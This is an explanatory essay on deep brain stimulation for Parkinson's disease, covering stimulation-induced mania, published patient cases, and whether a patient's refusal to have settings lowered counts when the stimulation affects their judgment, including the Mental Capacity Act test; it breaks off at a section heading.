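# Whether a Patient's Veto Over a Brain Stimulator Counts When the Stimulator Alters Their Judgment

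## How a brain stimulator is adjusted and what a patient can veto

In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen structure deep in the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders, especially Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disease that causes tremor, stiffness and slowness. The pulses can also change a person's mood. Some patients become elated or impulsive because of the stimulation, and a few of them have objected when a doctor proposed to turn it down. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's agreement before they change a treatment, but in these cases the device has already altered the mind of the person deciding. Few refusals of this kind are well documented.

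### The device and its settings

The hardware resembles a heart pacemaker. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders* (2025), a surgeon passes a thin insulated wire, called the lead, through a small opening in the skull until its tip is in the brain area to be stimulated. A second wire runs under the skin of the head, neck and shoulder to a battery-powered pulse generator about the size of a stopwatch, usually near the collarbone. In Parkinson's disease, the most common target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps hold back action.

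Most patients come to surgery after years on levodopa, the standard drug, which makes up for the brain's loss of the chemical messenger dopamine. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), which explains the agency's approval of a new stimulator function, describes how the drug's benefits become unreliable. Periods when a dose wears off can begin within two years, and about 40% of patients develop involuntary movements after four to six years. Stimulation is an option when drugs no longer control the symptoms adequately, but it helps only people who still respond to them to some degree. It does not slow the disease. It also does not improve thinking or memory, and the National Institutes of Health warn that it may worsen them.

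Four settings determine what the stimulation does.

| Setting | What it controls | Usual starting value | Can the patient change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Strength of each pulse, in volts or milliamps | None; the clinician finds it by testing | Often, within limits the clinician sets |
| Frequency | Number of pulses per second | 130 hertz | Only by switching to a program the clinician has prepared |
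| Pulse width | Duration of each pulse | 60 millionths of a second | Only by switching to a prepared program |
| Active contacts | Which metal contacts near the tip of the lead carry current | The contact that worked best during surgery | Only by switching to a prepared program |

To find good values, a clinician tests the contacts one at a time. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, a review, describes the usual routine. The clinician keeps frequency and pulse width constant and raises the amplitude in steps of half a volt or half a milliamp, noting the lowest level that relieves symptoms and the lowest that causes side effects. The useful range lies between the two. Stiffness is the easiest sign to use because it responds within seconds and the clinician can feel the change by bending the patient's wrist. Other benefits take much longer. *Developing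 a Deep Brain Stimulation Neuromodulation Network*, an account of one such service, reports that some symptoms take from a week to several months to respond.

Adjustment therefore takes a long time. Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease*, followed 145 patients in Cologne through their first year. Clinicians switched on the current five to seven days after surgery, and patients then spent several weeks in rehabilitation while staff adjusted amplitude and medication. The clinicians retested the contacts at three months and made further changes at six and twelve months. They changed the type of setting in 41% of patients between the three- and six-month visits, and in 34% between six and twelve months. Proposals to change the settings are thus routine, and they nearly always concern movement.

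Drug doses also change over the same months. In Cologne the daily dose (converted to levodopa equivalent) fell from an average of about 1,100 milligrams before surgery to a median of 520 milligrams three months after. These drugs also affect behaviour, so a change in a patient's behaviour after surgery can have more than one cause.

### What a patient can do without a clinician

Patients go home with a handset. According to Medtronic's web page *How to use your patient programmer*, every user can turn the therapy on or off and check the battery. Patients can adjust the stimulation only "within options programmed by your doctor". If the clinician has enabled these functions, they can raise or lower the stimulation, switch between prepared groups of settings and go back to earlier ones. Everything else, including changing the limits, requires the clinician's programmer.

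The patient can switch the stimulator off, but this power is limited in practice because doing so brings back the symptoms that led to surgery. The range of settings the patient can choose from may matter more in a dispute. If a clinician lowers the amplitude but leaves that range wide, the patient can raise the amplitude again at home.

Few patients seem to want more control than this. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) questioned 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again three and six months after it. They expected the wish for control to grow, but it shrank. Among the 39 patients whose interviews they analysed in full, the share who spoke of wanting primary control fell from 49% before surgery to 31% at six months, while the share who spoke of wanting none rose from 54% to 77% (a patient could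 voice both wishes). Some still felt strongly that they should have control, and one said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." The study was not about patients with altered mood, so it cannot show what an elated patient wants, but it suggests that disputes over the settings are uncommon.

### What stops when the current stops

Stimulation is often described as reversible, which is roughly right for movement. Temperli, Ghika and colleagues (2003), in *How do parkinsonian signs return after discontinuation of subthalamic DBS?*, switched off the stimulators of 35 patients and scored their movement at intervals over four hours. Tremor came back within minutes. Slowness and stiffness returned over half an hour to an hour, and problems with posture and walking worsened steadily over three to four hours. By two hours the patients had reached 90% of their total worsening.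 Temperli and colleagues concluded that a clinician needs to allow at least three hours for this fading, known as washout, before judging the effect of stimulation. When they switched the current on again, the patients improved faster than they had declined.

Those are measurements of movement, and mood may not change on the same timetable. *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, a study of ten patients, includes two who became euphoric and overtalkative while clinicians were adjusting their settings. Their symptoms disappeared immediately once staff reduced or stopped the stimulation. Other patients recovered more slowly. In *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, Lellis, Herbas and da Silva (2024) reviewed eleven studies that included only six patients with mania or its milder form. One patient's symptoms came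 under control 48 hours after clinicians cut the frequency from 130 to 5 hertz. Another's faded over three days after clinicians moved the stimulation higher in the nucleus. A third patient's mania with psychosis lasted six weeks after the stimulation had stopped, and he needed hospital care, lithium and an antipsychotic. Lellis and colleagues connect that case with possible lasting changes in the brain circuits that the current had been stimulating.

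Some effects of the implant don't depend on the current. Inserting the lead injures a little tissue, and *Basal ganglia neurophysiological markers of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, a systematic review, attributes the common loss of verbal fluency after surgery mainly to that injury. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, add scarring around the electrode and perhaps minor long-term changes in how neurons connect, though they attribute most of the effect to the current. A patient with the stimulator off therefore still differs from how they were before surgery, with a scarred lead track, often a much lower drug dose, and Parkinson's symptoms returning minute by minute.

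### Elation, mania and impulse control disorders

Hypomania and mania are states of abnormally high energy and confidence, with an abnormally raised or irritable mood. Mania is more severe and can include delusions. Patients in the studies that Lellis and colleagues reviewed had racing thoughts, rapid speech, sleeplessness and inflated ideas of themselves, and some gambled or drove dangerously. The FDA lists hypomania as a possible adverse effect of the stimulator and says such effects may be temporary or permanent.

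Many episodes are milder or briefer than a formal diagnosis requires. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, use the looser term "elevated mood" for these and report that they occur in roughly 4 to 15% of Parkinson's patients with subthalamic stimulation. They also filmed an episode in a 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history. He was calm until the clinicians activated one additional contact on the left lead, at 2.5 volts. He immediately felt ecstatic, paced the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score on a mood questionnaire, where lower scores mean better mood, fell from 51 to minus 4, then rose to 46 after the clinicians restored the earlier settings. The extra contact probably had this effect because it spread current into the lower, inner part of the subthalamic nucleus, which is connected to circuits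 for emotion.

This man did not resist the correction. After an earlier episode he had gone to a neurologist himself, and the neurologist changed the settings. But at the height of that episode, when he could not stop laughing, he denied being euphoric and did not recognise that he was acting impulsively. A patient in that condition could plausibly see no reason to have the stimulation reduced.

Impulse control disorders are a separate problem. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) defines them as pathological gambling, compulsive shopping, eating and sexual behaviour, and related habits such as overuse of dopamine drugs. They affect up to about a quarter of medicated Parkinson's patients. Medication is the main cause, and the disorders mostly improve after surgery, presumably because doses fall, although some patients develop one for the first time.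 The cause matters in a dispute about settings. If a drug is causing a patient's gambling, turning down the stimulator will not cure it, and may make things worse if the patient then needs more of the drug to move.

### Three vetoes that are easy to confuse

A veto here means that a user refuses a proposed change to a device or cancels something the device does. People tend to confuse three situations that the term covers.

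In the central case, a clinician proposes a lower amplitude or a different contact during a clinic visit, and the patient refuses. If the clinician accepts the refusal, the stimulation that may have influenced it continues. Overriding the refusal would take only a few moments with the programming device and no surgery, but it would alter the patient's brain activity against their stated will.

A patient may instead demand more stimulation than the handset permits. This is only a request, so a clinician who thinks it harmful can decline it without overriding the patient, who is left as before. The same elation might prompt a patient both to demand an increase and to refuse a reduction, but a report that a patient asked for more stimulation is not evidence that the patient would have refused a reduction.

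With closed-loop stimulation, the device adjusts the amplitude automatically in response to signals it records from the brain. The FDA approved this function for Parkinson's disease on Medtronic stimulators in February 2025, and patients can pause it from the handset. Stimulation then continues at a fixed level that the clinician programmed earlier, so the patient has rejected the automatic adjustment without choosing the level that replaces it. If that level is high enough to lift the patient's mood, pausing will not remove this influence. Patients can also pause the function without a clinician present to ask why or to notice that they seem unusually cheerful.

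### The circle

Suppose a clinician proposes to lower the amplitude. The patient's answer depends on how they weigh better movement against the trouble their behaviour is causing. The amplitude affects their mood, and their mood affects that weighing, so the current setting influences their judgment about whether to change it. Lowering the amplitude before asking does not fully solve the problem, because the patient's state still influences their answer, and they may now have a tremor and stiffness.

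A patient who refuses to have a high setting lowered may still be right. They may want to keep it because they can walk on it, and would give the same reason in any mood. But because the stimulator can alter the judgment they use to decide about it, the usual assumption that a patient's answer is independent of the treatment no longer holds.

How much that matters depends partly on decisional capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Capacity is judged for a particular decision at a particular time. Meier and D'Sa distinguish threshold effects of stimulation, which give a person capacity or take it away, from supra-threshold effects, which change what the person chooses but leave capacity intact. Supra-threshold effects are harder to deal with because a patient can fully understand the risks, reason about them competently,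 and still accept risks that they would have rejected at another setting.

Philosophers do not agree even on which value is at stake. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, points to a single patient's decision that one philosopher, Kraemer, read as a matter of authenticity and another, Glannon, as a matter of autonomy. Five views on whose decision should count are in play:

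- A patient who has decisional capacity may refuse a change, whatever the stimulation has done to their mood.
- Clinicians should ask the patient again with the stimulation changed, and compare the answers.
- Instructions that the patient gave in advance should prevail over a later refusal.
- A refusal counts only if the patient recognises the choice as their own.
- Someone independent must check the decision before anyone acts on it.

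## Patients who became manic or impulsive under stimulation and resisted a change

Clinicians who publish cases of stimulation-induced mania usually describe the symptoms and settings in detail but write little about what the patient wanted. One exception is a report that contains the clearest example of a patient refusing to have the settings corrected while manic.

### A refusal during mania

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mosley, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor treated in Brisbane. He had a history of depression and had had Parkinson's disease for five years, and the drugs for Parkinson's made him too nauseous to keep taking them. After surgery, his score on a standard movement scale, where lower is better, fell from 47 to 12, and he said that his depression and anxiety had lifted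 the minute he opened his eyes.

A psychiatrist found him talkative and slightly elated at every scheduled visit over the following months. He admitted that his speech had become more aggressive. He and his wife both strongly resisted any further adjustment of the device. He was "deadly worried about going back to being depressed and anxious", and she was pleased that he now spent his days with friends or fishing instead of in front of the television. The stimulation may well have influenced his view, but he gave an ordinary reason for it, and his wife, who had no implant, agreed with him.

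Nine months after the operation, clinicians activated a second contact on the right lead to treat the remaining symptoms on the left side of his body. His mental state did not change immediately. A week after he left hospital, his family contacted the centre because he had become preoccupied with gambling and was constantly irritable. He refused to return for an adjustment. The police then caught him driving dangerously, and the psychiatrists who assessed him as an emergency found him floridly manic. He believed that his stimulation clinicians were conspiring with senior police officers to damage his reputation. He came to believe that his wife was also involved and threatened to kill her.

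The case report does not record when these delusions began. If he already held them when he refused to come back, he probably lacked decisional capacity, since a man who thinks his doctors are plotting against him can hardly weigh their advice. Nobody could assess this at the time because he refused by staying away, and he was reached only after an arrest and a psychiatric detention.

Clinicians switched off the patient's stimulator. His Parkinson's symptoms returned immediately, but his mania lasted another six weeks, which he spent in hospital as an involuntary patient. The review by Lellis and colleagues includes his case. He and his family then asked clinicians to switch the stimulator back on. They slowly raised it to the earlier level, and his good mood returned without the mania.

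Even after he recovered and went home to his wife, he never accepted that the stimulation had anything to do with the episode, or that he had been psychiatrically unwell. His case counts against the argument, sometimes made for overriding a refusal, that the patient will be grateful afterwards.

### A competent choice of mania

A Dutch case also involves mania under stimulation, but the patient made his decision with the stimulation off. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in his subthalamic nucleus three years earlier. He came into hospital with mania that a mood stabiliser had failed to control. His behaviour was chaotic, and he had grandiose ideas and serious debts. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

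Changing the settings restored the patient's normal mood, and with it his insight and judgment, but left him bedridden. The clinicians could not find a setting between the two states. He could live either in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably and manage daily activities.

The doctors judged him competent to decide when the stimulator was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward. He entered the ward under a legal commitment, as he wished. The commitment was presumably necessary because he could no longer validly consent to staying there once the stimulator was back on.

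So he was competent when he chose a future in which he would be incompetent, and the case does not include a refusal made while manic. The stimulator was off, so it could not have directly biased his choice. He was under other pressures, above all because he was lying in bed unable to move while he compared the two lives. But those pressures came from his disease, and anyone choosing a treatment for a severe illness faces something similar.

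Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) discussed his case thirteen years later in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of stimulation in psychiatry. They reported that at first some levels of stimulation were high enough to help his movement without disinhibiting him and impairing his judgment. As the disease progressed, that range shrank until no such level remained. A setting that suits both the patient and the clinician can therefore disappear even if nobody adjusts the device.

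### Ten patients and their spouses

The best-known words about resisting a reduction in stimulation are the title of an interview study by Mosley, Robinson and colleagues, "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down". Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) discuss the study in answering their critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*. From a group of 91 people who had subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the researchers chose ten who had developed psychiatric symptoms that the team attributed to the stimulation. A psychiatrist at the Brisbane centre interviewed these patients and, separately, their spouses six to twelve months after surgery, when the symptoms had gone.

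| Patient | Behaviour under stimulation | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, man, 64 | Crude language, sports betting, buying a sports car at an online auction, threatening to set up a rival stimulation programme | Higher contacts and a narrower electric field |
| 2, man, 61 | Heavy drinking, a spree on camping equipment, assault on his wife, a suicide attempt | A narrower field |
| 3, man, 62 | Trying to open a nightclub, driving a mobility scooter on a busy highway | Lower amplitude |
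| 4, man, 46 | Buying expensive wine and paintings, soliciting sex online | Higher contacts, a narrower field and lower amplitude |
| 5, man, 67 | Abrupt elation and irritability, demanding sex from his wife | Higher contacts and lower amplitude |
| 6, man, 64 | Gambling, threats, dangerous driving, mania | Switch-off, hospital and drugs, then a return to the earlier settings |
| 7, man, 36 | A newly forceful manner, agitation, preoccupation with sex | Higher contacts and a narrower field; after a relapse, lower amplitude |
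| 8, man, 71 | Calling his clinicians incompetent, trying to buy the art on the hospital walls | Lower amplitude |
| 9, woman, 61 | Outbursts of anger at her husband, compulsive spending | Surgery to move the right electrode, after reprogramming had failed |
| 10, man, 54 | Irritability, dangerous driving, threats of aggression | Higher contacts and a narrower field |

Patient 6 is the factory supervisor. Anyone adding up cases across the two publications has to count him once.

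The paper's title quotes Patient 1, a retired senior government administrator. When the interviewer asked where his urges came from, he said they came largely from boredom and were an expression of his own free will, and that he was thinking about such things more because his brain was more active. He said he wouldn't want that any other way: "So woe betides anybody who tries to turn ..."

The patient's symptoms ended three months after surgery, when clinicians moved the stimulation to higher contacts and narrowed the field. The study contains no sign that he resisted those changes. He was interviewed later, while still receiving stimulation but, in the psychiatrist's judgment, no longer ill. He warned against reducing the stimulation, but no one had proposed that, so his warning was not a veto. It does show that a patient can value what stimulation does to his mind, and expect to defend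 it, after the acute disturbance is over.

Patient 2 came closer to resisting. His wife said he had so much energy that friends would ask whether he was "switched on today, or switched up". When clinicians reduced the stimulation, he needed an afternoon nap, which he disliked. She likened his enjoyment of the energy to an addiction, and the researchers thought he had actively sought the mood that higher stimulation gave him. That preference carried serious risks, since an earlier increase had preceded his assault on his wife and his suicide attempt. However, he is not reported to have refused a reduction.

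Participants disagreed about whether the device was to blame for their behavior, and several gave inconsistent accounts. Patient 2 felt he had acted of his own free will but also said "that wasn't me at all". Patient 6 credited the stimulation with curing his depression but said he gave his grandchildren lavish presents because he had grown up poor. Patient 4 remembered having no control and no filter. Patient 9 thought she was gradually gaining control of her outspokenness, but her husband said that she got worse every time the voltage went up and that she still believed she had been fine.

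Many of them saw in the changes a "real" self that Parkinson's disease had taken away, sometimes a much younger one. The wife of patient 1 said that he had returned to the uncompromising personality of his early twenties, but more intense. Patients and spouses who had noticed that the behaviour followed a change in settings were more likely to call it inauthentic and beyond control. They also tended to blame the stimulation for irritability and quarrels but to see energy and generosity as the old self returning. A patient who believes that stimulation has restored their real self has a motive to refuse a reduction, since it would seem to take that self away again.

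Spouses can raise the alarm about these changes, but almost everyone said they had been unprepared. Each couple had attended an hour-long education session that covered the risks. One wife said she would have sought help sooner if she had expected a personality change. Even so, patients and spouses said they would choose the operation again because it improved movement.

The interviewer was the psychiatrist who had assessed the patients throughout and already believed that the stimulation had caused their behaviour, a weakness the study's authors acknowledge. A second researcher with no clinical connection to the patients coded the transcripts independently. This helps guard against bias in the analysis, but it couldn't affect what patients were willing to tell their own doctor.

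### Patients who turned the current back up

At least one patient has reversed a reduction at home without refusing anything in the clinic. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, a chart review from the University of California, San Francisco, describes "Mr. E", a 73-year-old man whose clinicians had told him to raise the amplitude by a tenth of a milliamp a day. After ten days he was sleeping little and spending 10 to 12 hours a day researching Parkinson's disease online, convinced that he would solve it. The clinicians turned the device off for a week. He later worked the amplitude back up and became disorganised and impulsive, so they cut it to 2.5 milliamps and narrowed the stimulation field.

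His mood settled, but the new setting did not control his movement well enough. He raised the amplitude on his own, and above 3.1 milliamps the rapid speech and restless activity returned. Bringing it back to 2.5 milliamps stopped them permanently.

Mr. E in effect reversed his doctors' decision. He seems to have done so when his mood was no longer elevated, and poor movement control is enough to explain his choice, so the case doesn't show a manic patient trying to stay manic. Another man in the review, "Mr. B", also adjusted his own stimulator. He turned the current up before exercise, became impulsive and talked fast for ten or fifteen minutes, and then turned it down again himself.

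### How often mania occurs, and how often patients refuse

Estimates of how many patients become manic or hypomanic depend on which patients are counted and how carefully they are assessed. *Underlying Neurobiology and Clinical Correlates of Mania Status* (2012), a literature review, cites a pooled figure of 4% from 82 studies with almost 1,400 patients, but notes that those studies had no standard way of assessing psychiatric effects. In the San Francisco review, stimulation caused an episode of elevated mood in 9 of 82 patients (11%). That review included only patients the centre's psychiatrist had evaluated, which probably raises the figure. The Brisbane researchers estimated that about 10% of patients have unintended changes of mood or behaviour, a category broader than mania.

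The highest of these figures comes from the study best designed to measure how often mania occurs. Prange, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Mania induced by STN-DBS*, followed 111 consecutive patients at two centres for a year, and 18 of them (16.2%) developed mania. Seventeen of the 18 were men. A prospective study like this one is less likely to miss episodes than a search of old records, so the older figures may well be too low.

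None of these studies reports how many patients refused a change. Twelve of the 18 manic patients recovered within a month, after clinicians had moved the stimulation and reduced their drugs. The speed of recovery suggests that most patients let their doctors make the change, or at least did not delay it for long, but the researchers did not report what the patients said.

In the cases described here, only one man clearly refused a correction while manic. Leentjens's patient chose with the stimulation off, patient 1 issued a warning after his symptoms had ended, and Mr. E adjusted his own handset. Some patients with electrodes in reward areas have asked for more current, which is a request rather than a veto. Clinicians may have left other refusals unreported or mentioned them only in passing, so this count may be incomplete, but one case is very little evidence for a general claim about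 how such patients behave.

### Where in the nucleus the current acts

The upper, outer part of the subthalamic nucleus contains a region for movement, while the lower, inner (ventromedial) part deals more with thinking and emotion. The nucleus is so small that current meant for the movement region can reach the ventromedial part. Current spreads further at higher amplitudes. It also spreads further in monopolar stimulation, where the battery case serves as one pole, than in bipolar stimulation, where both poles are on the lead. Clinicians in Brisbane could therefore end several episodes by moving the stimulation to a higher contact or switching from monopolar to bipolar.

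The 2012 review collected 17 published patients with mania or hypomania, and in 14 of them the active contact was ventromedial. The mania resolved in 12 of those 14 after clinicians moved the stimulation upwards and outwards. In nine of the 12 they changed only the contact, and in the other three they also changed the voltage or the arrangement of the poles. Prange and colleagues found nearly the same proportion in their prospective group, where 15 of 18 cases involved ventromedial contacts. This supports the review's finding because the prospective cases were not limited to those doctors had found striking enough to publish.

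Researchers have not settled which tissue is responsible. One group, described in the 2012 review, reconstructed the positions of ten contacts that produced hypomania in five patients and located nine of them in the substantia nigra, just below the nucleus. Others suspect the medial forebrain bundle, a nearby tract of dopamine fibres in the brain's reward circuitry. In the Brisbane case report, a computer model of the electric field showed no significant role for the substantia nigra. The model suggested that the right-hand contact the factory supervisor's clinicians had chosen for long-term use, after early testing, already reached about 85% of the emotional part of the nucleus and only 13% of the movement part. If the model is right, his cheerfulness on that contact and his later mania may have had the same source. Mosley, Marsh and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

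Researchers also disagree about who is at risk. The San Francisco clinicians stress psychiatric history, because all four of their patients who became elated at low amplitudes had a relevant personal or family history. Prange and colleagues looked for risk factors before surgery and found none. In the 2012 review, only 4 of 17 patients had a history of depression or drug-induced mood disorder. So a clinic can't rely on screening to identify patients whose later refusals might be in doubt.

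A patient may have a good reason to resist a change if the contact that lifts their mood is also the one that best controls movement, as it was in several of the San Francisco cases. One man had his best tremor control on a contact that made him giddy and restless within hours, while a higher contact did not affect his mood but treated his tremor inadequately. He eventually tolerated the first contact because his clinicians raised the voltage slowly. In the prospective study, patients who had been manic did as well at one year, in movement and otherwise, as patients who had not. For most people, then, the conflict seems to be temporary, and a clinician can honestly tell a reluctant patient so. Leentjens's patient, however, had no acceptable setting to move to.

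### Whether the stimulation is to blame

All of this assumes that the current causes the behaviour. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that ethicists accept such claims too readily. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that stimulation changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They found that theoretical papers were multiplying, while first-hand studies were scarce and authors relied heavily on single case reports. They suggested that some of the trouble might come from earlier psychiatric problems, or from strained family relationships around a major operation. In their 2020 reply, Gilbert and colleagues also worried that people who would benefit from surgery might delay or refuse it because of fears that ethicists had spread without good evidence.

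The objection weakens sweeping claims about identity. In Brisbane, none of the ten patients or their spouses thought that stimulation had changed who the patient was. Dramatic outcomes are also more likely to appear in case reports, and Parkinson's drugs can cause gambling and hypersexuality without stimulation. The Brisbane researchers note that serious psychiatric side effects are about as common in comparable patients treated with drugs alone, and that patients' moods may also rise simply because they can move again.

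Mania is easier to test than a change of self, because clinicians can change the stimulator's setting and observe the effect. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues made a similar argument in their reply to the original paper, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018). According to Gilbert and colleagues' summary, they argued that a randomised trial may be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes a change of this kind, but that comparing the same patient under different conditions might. Two other critics, Bluhm and Cabrera, pointed out that randomised trials are bad at detecting rare side effects.

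Several studies compared the same patient under different stimulation settings. In *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, clinicians waited a month after surgery, withheld dopamine drugs for at least 12 hours and then raised the voltage step by step. When hypomania occurred, it began within a minute, which is poorly explained by a drug dose or the immediate aftermath of surgery. These states were brief, so the researchers had to drop the usual requirement that hypomania last for days. However, in four of the five patients described from San Francisco, elevated mood returned each time clinicians used the same contacts. The 2012 review includes five patients whose mania appeared with lower contacts and disappeared with higher ones.

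This is strong evidence that stimulation can cause the state, but weaker evidence that it is the only cause in a given patient. Mr. B behaved without inhibition two days after surgery, before the device was switched on. He was also taking much more medication than his doctors had prescribed. Yet his later episodes came only when he raised the amplitude. Drugs, surgery and current can all contribute to such behaviour in the same person, so a clinician who proposes reducing the current may be right that it is a cause but unable to promise that the behaviour will stop.

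The factory supervisor fits the pattern only partly. His mania began within about a week of clinicians activating a second contact, and he was taking no dopamine drugs that could explain it. He stayed well when they returned him to the earlier settings, although by then he was also on lithium. But his symptoms did not subside when the current was reduced. If his doctors had switched the stimulator off to ask him again about the adjustment he had refused, he would still have been manic when he answered.

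## The view that a patient with decisional capacity may refuse

For months before his mania, the factory supervisor in Brisbane was talkative, slightly elated and firmly against any further adjustment of his stimulator. On the first of the five views, his doctors had to determine only whether he had decisional capacity. If he did, he was entitled to refuse, even if the stimulation had helped make him want to.

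### Why the source of a preference might not matter

Illness and treatment often shape patients' preferences. Severe pain can make someone agree to an operation they would otherwise avoid, and a drug can make someone calmer about a risk. Doctors don't discard such decisions if the patient is still able to decide. Meier and D'Sa note that taking a prescribed psychoactive drug does not in itself overturn the legal presumption that an adult has capacity, and they argue that having a stimulator should not overturn it either.

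Turning the stimulation down would not free the patient's judgment from medical influences either. In *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018) report that about 20% of people with Parkinson's disease have major depression, and warn that depression can make patients too pessimistic about treatment, just as excitement can make them too optimistic. A doctor who ignores a patient's refusal when the patient is elated, but acts on the same patient's consent when they are in low spirits, is only choosing one influence over another.

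English judges have described the right to refuse very broadly. MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, quoted an earlier judge, Lord Donaldson, who held that a competent adult may choose for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". If a patient needs no reason at all, it is hard to see why a reason partly caused by an electrode should count for less. MacDonald also quoted a warning that professionals who care for vulnerable adults, and judges who hear their cases, may feel drawn towards the outcome that best protects the person. Doctors have less room to act on that feeling if they are allowed to consider only whether the patient has capacity.

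A refusal to have stimulation reduced fits this principle imperfectly. Lord Donaldson described a right to refuse treatment, or to choose among the treatments on offer. A patient who refuses a reduction also keeps receiving a level of stimulation that the doctor may no longer want to offer. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug, but a stimulator keeps running until someone reprogrammes it, so a supporter of the view has to treat the reprogramming as the intervention that the patient is refusing. That seems reasonable, because reprogramming acts on the patient's brain. But the patient in MacDonald's case was refusing dialysis, which she had to undergo three times a week, so his judgment does not settle whether reprogramming counts as such an intervention.

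### The Mental Capacity Act, step by step

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires doctors and courts to presume that a person has capacity. Anyone who disagrees must prove incapacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not, so the patient decides if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help that person decide. For someone with Parkinson's disease, that might mean using plain language, choosing a time when their medication is working, or inviting a relative. Meier and D'Sa would also ask again with the stimulator switched on or off. This last step is awkward because it may involve the change the patient is refusing.

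Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out four abilities, and a person who lacks any one of them is unable to make the decision:

- understanding the relevant information, if necessary from a simplified explanation;
- retaining it, though a short time can be enough;
- using or weighing it in the process of deciding;
- communicating the decision by any means.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding. A patient considering a reduction in stimulation would need to know that it might bring back stiffness or low mood, and that leaving the stimulation unchanged might lead to reckless spending, family quarrels or full mania.

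Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity only if their inability to decide results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The disturbance can be temporary, so hypomania caused by a stimulator could qualify. But an assessor should first look at whether the person can decide, and only then at the cause of any inability. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report September 2026 The Wider Context* (2026) describes a case in which an expert started with a diagnosis instead. The judge, Carmel Wall, held that the expert had come to see the man's decision-making through that diagnosis, which substantially undermined the expert's assessment. Wall found that he did have capacity to conduct his case. A psychiatrist who already knows that a patient's active contact lies in the emotional part of the subthalamic nucleus could easily make the same mistake.

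An unwise decision does not prove incapacity. MacDonald quoted another judge who warned against letting "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity", and in particular against judging patients' capacity by whether they accept medical advice. Others may decide for a person only when that person lacks capacity, and they must then act in the person's best interests.

Assessors judge capacity separately for each decision, so the supervisor's two refusals have to be considered separately. Nothing in the case report suggests that he was unable to weigh the information in the early months, so on this view his first refusal probably counted. His later refusal to return to the clinic may not have counted, because his delusions could already have begun.

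Clinicians in the United States usually look for understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the expression of a choice. *Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease*, a symposium report, describes the same abilities and adds that a loss of capacity can be temporary. The main difference from the English list is appreciation, which Mandarelli and colleagues explain as patients' ability to judge whether they really have the diagnosed condition and whether the proposed treatment would be useful to them. The English Act does not list appreciation separately, so an assessor there has to consider it as part of understanding or weighing. Appreciation matters a good deal with elated patients. A patient who denies being euphoric, as the man whom Coutinho and colleagues filmed once did, might understand an explanation of hypomania without accepting that any of it applied to them.

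### Threshold and supra-threshold effects

People's abilities vary by degree, but in law a patient either has capacity or lacks it. Meier and D'Sa therefore separate effects that move a patient across the legal threshold from those that only alter the choice. Their invented example of a threshold effect is Margaret, a 52-year-old with epilepsy. Seizures make it difficult for her to retain and weigh complex information when her stimulator is off, but she can decide when it is on. The effect was reversed in the patient whom Leentjens and colleagues treated, who was competent only with the stimulator off.

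Meier and D'Sa illustrate a supra-threshold effect with Ruth, another invented patient, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that might remove it. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she finds the harder operation's risks and long recovery unacceptable. When it is off, she feels able to face them. She passes the legal test for capacity in both states.

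On the capacity view, a stimulator's effect on judgment changes who decides only if it moves the patient across the threshold for decisional capacity. Meier and D'Sa accept this for decisions about the stimulator's settings. Clinicians may inform a competent patient, discuss the matter and recommend a change, but they cannot insist on one.

Full mania will often produce a threshold effect. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* cites a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. The paper reports a strong link between this impairment and loss of insight into one's own mental state, and says capacity often returns in about a month. These patients were ill enough to need hospital care, so the figure is weak evidence about the capacity of someone who is sleeping less and talking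 faster but still managing at home.

### A patient who knows the risks and gives them little weight

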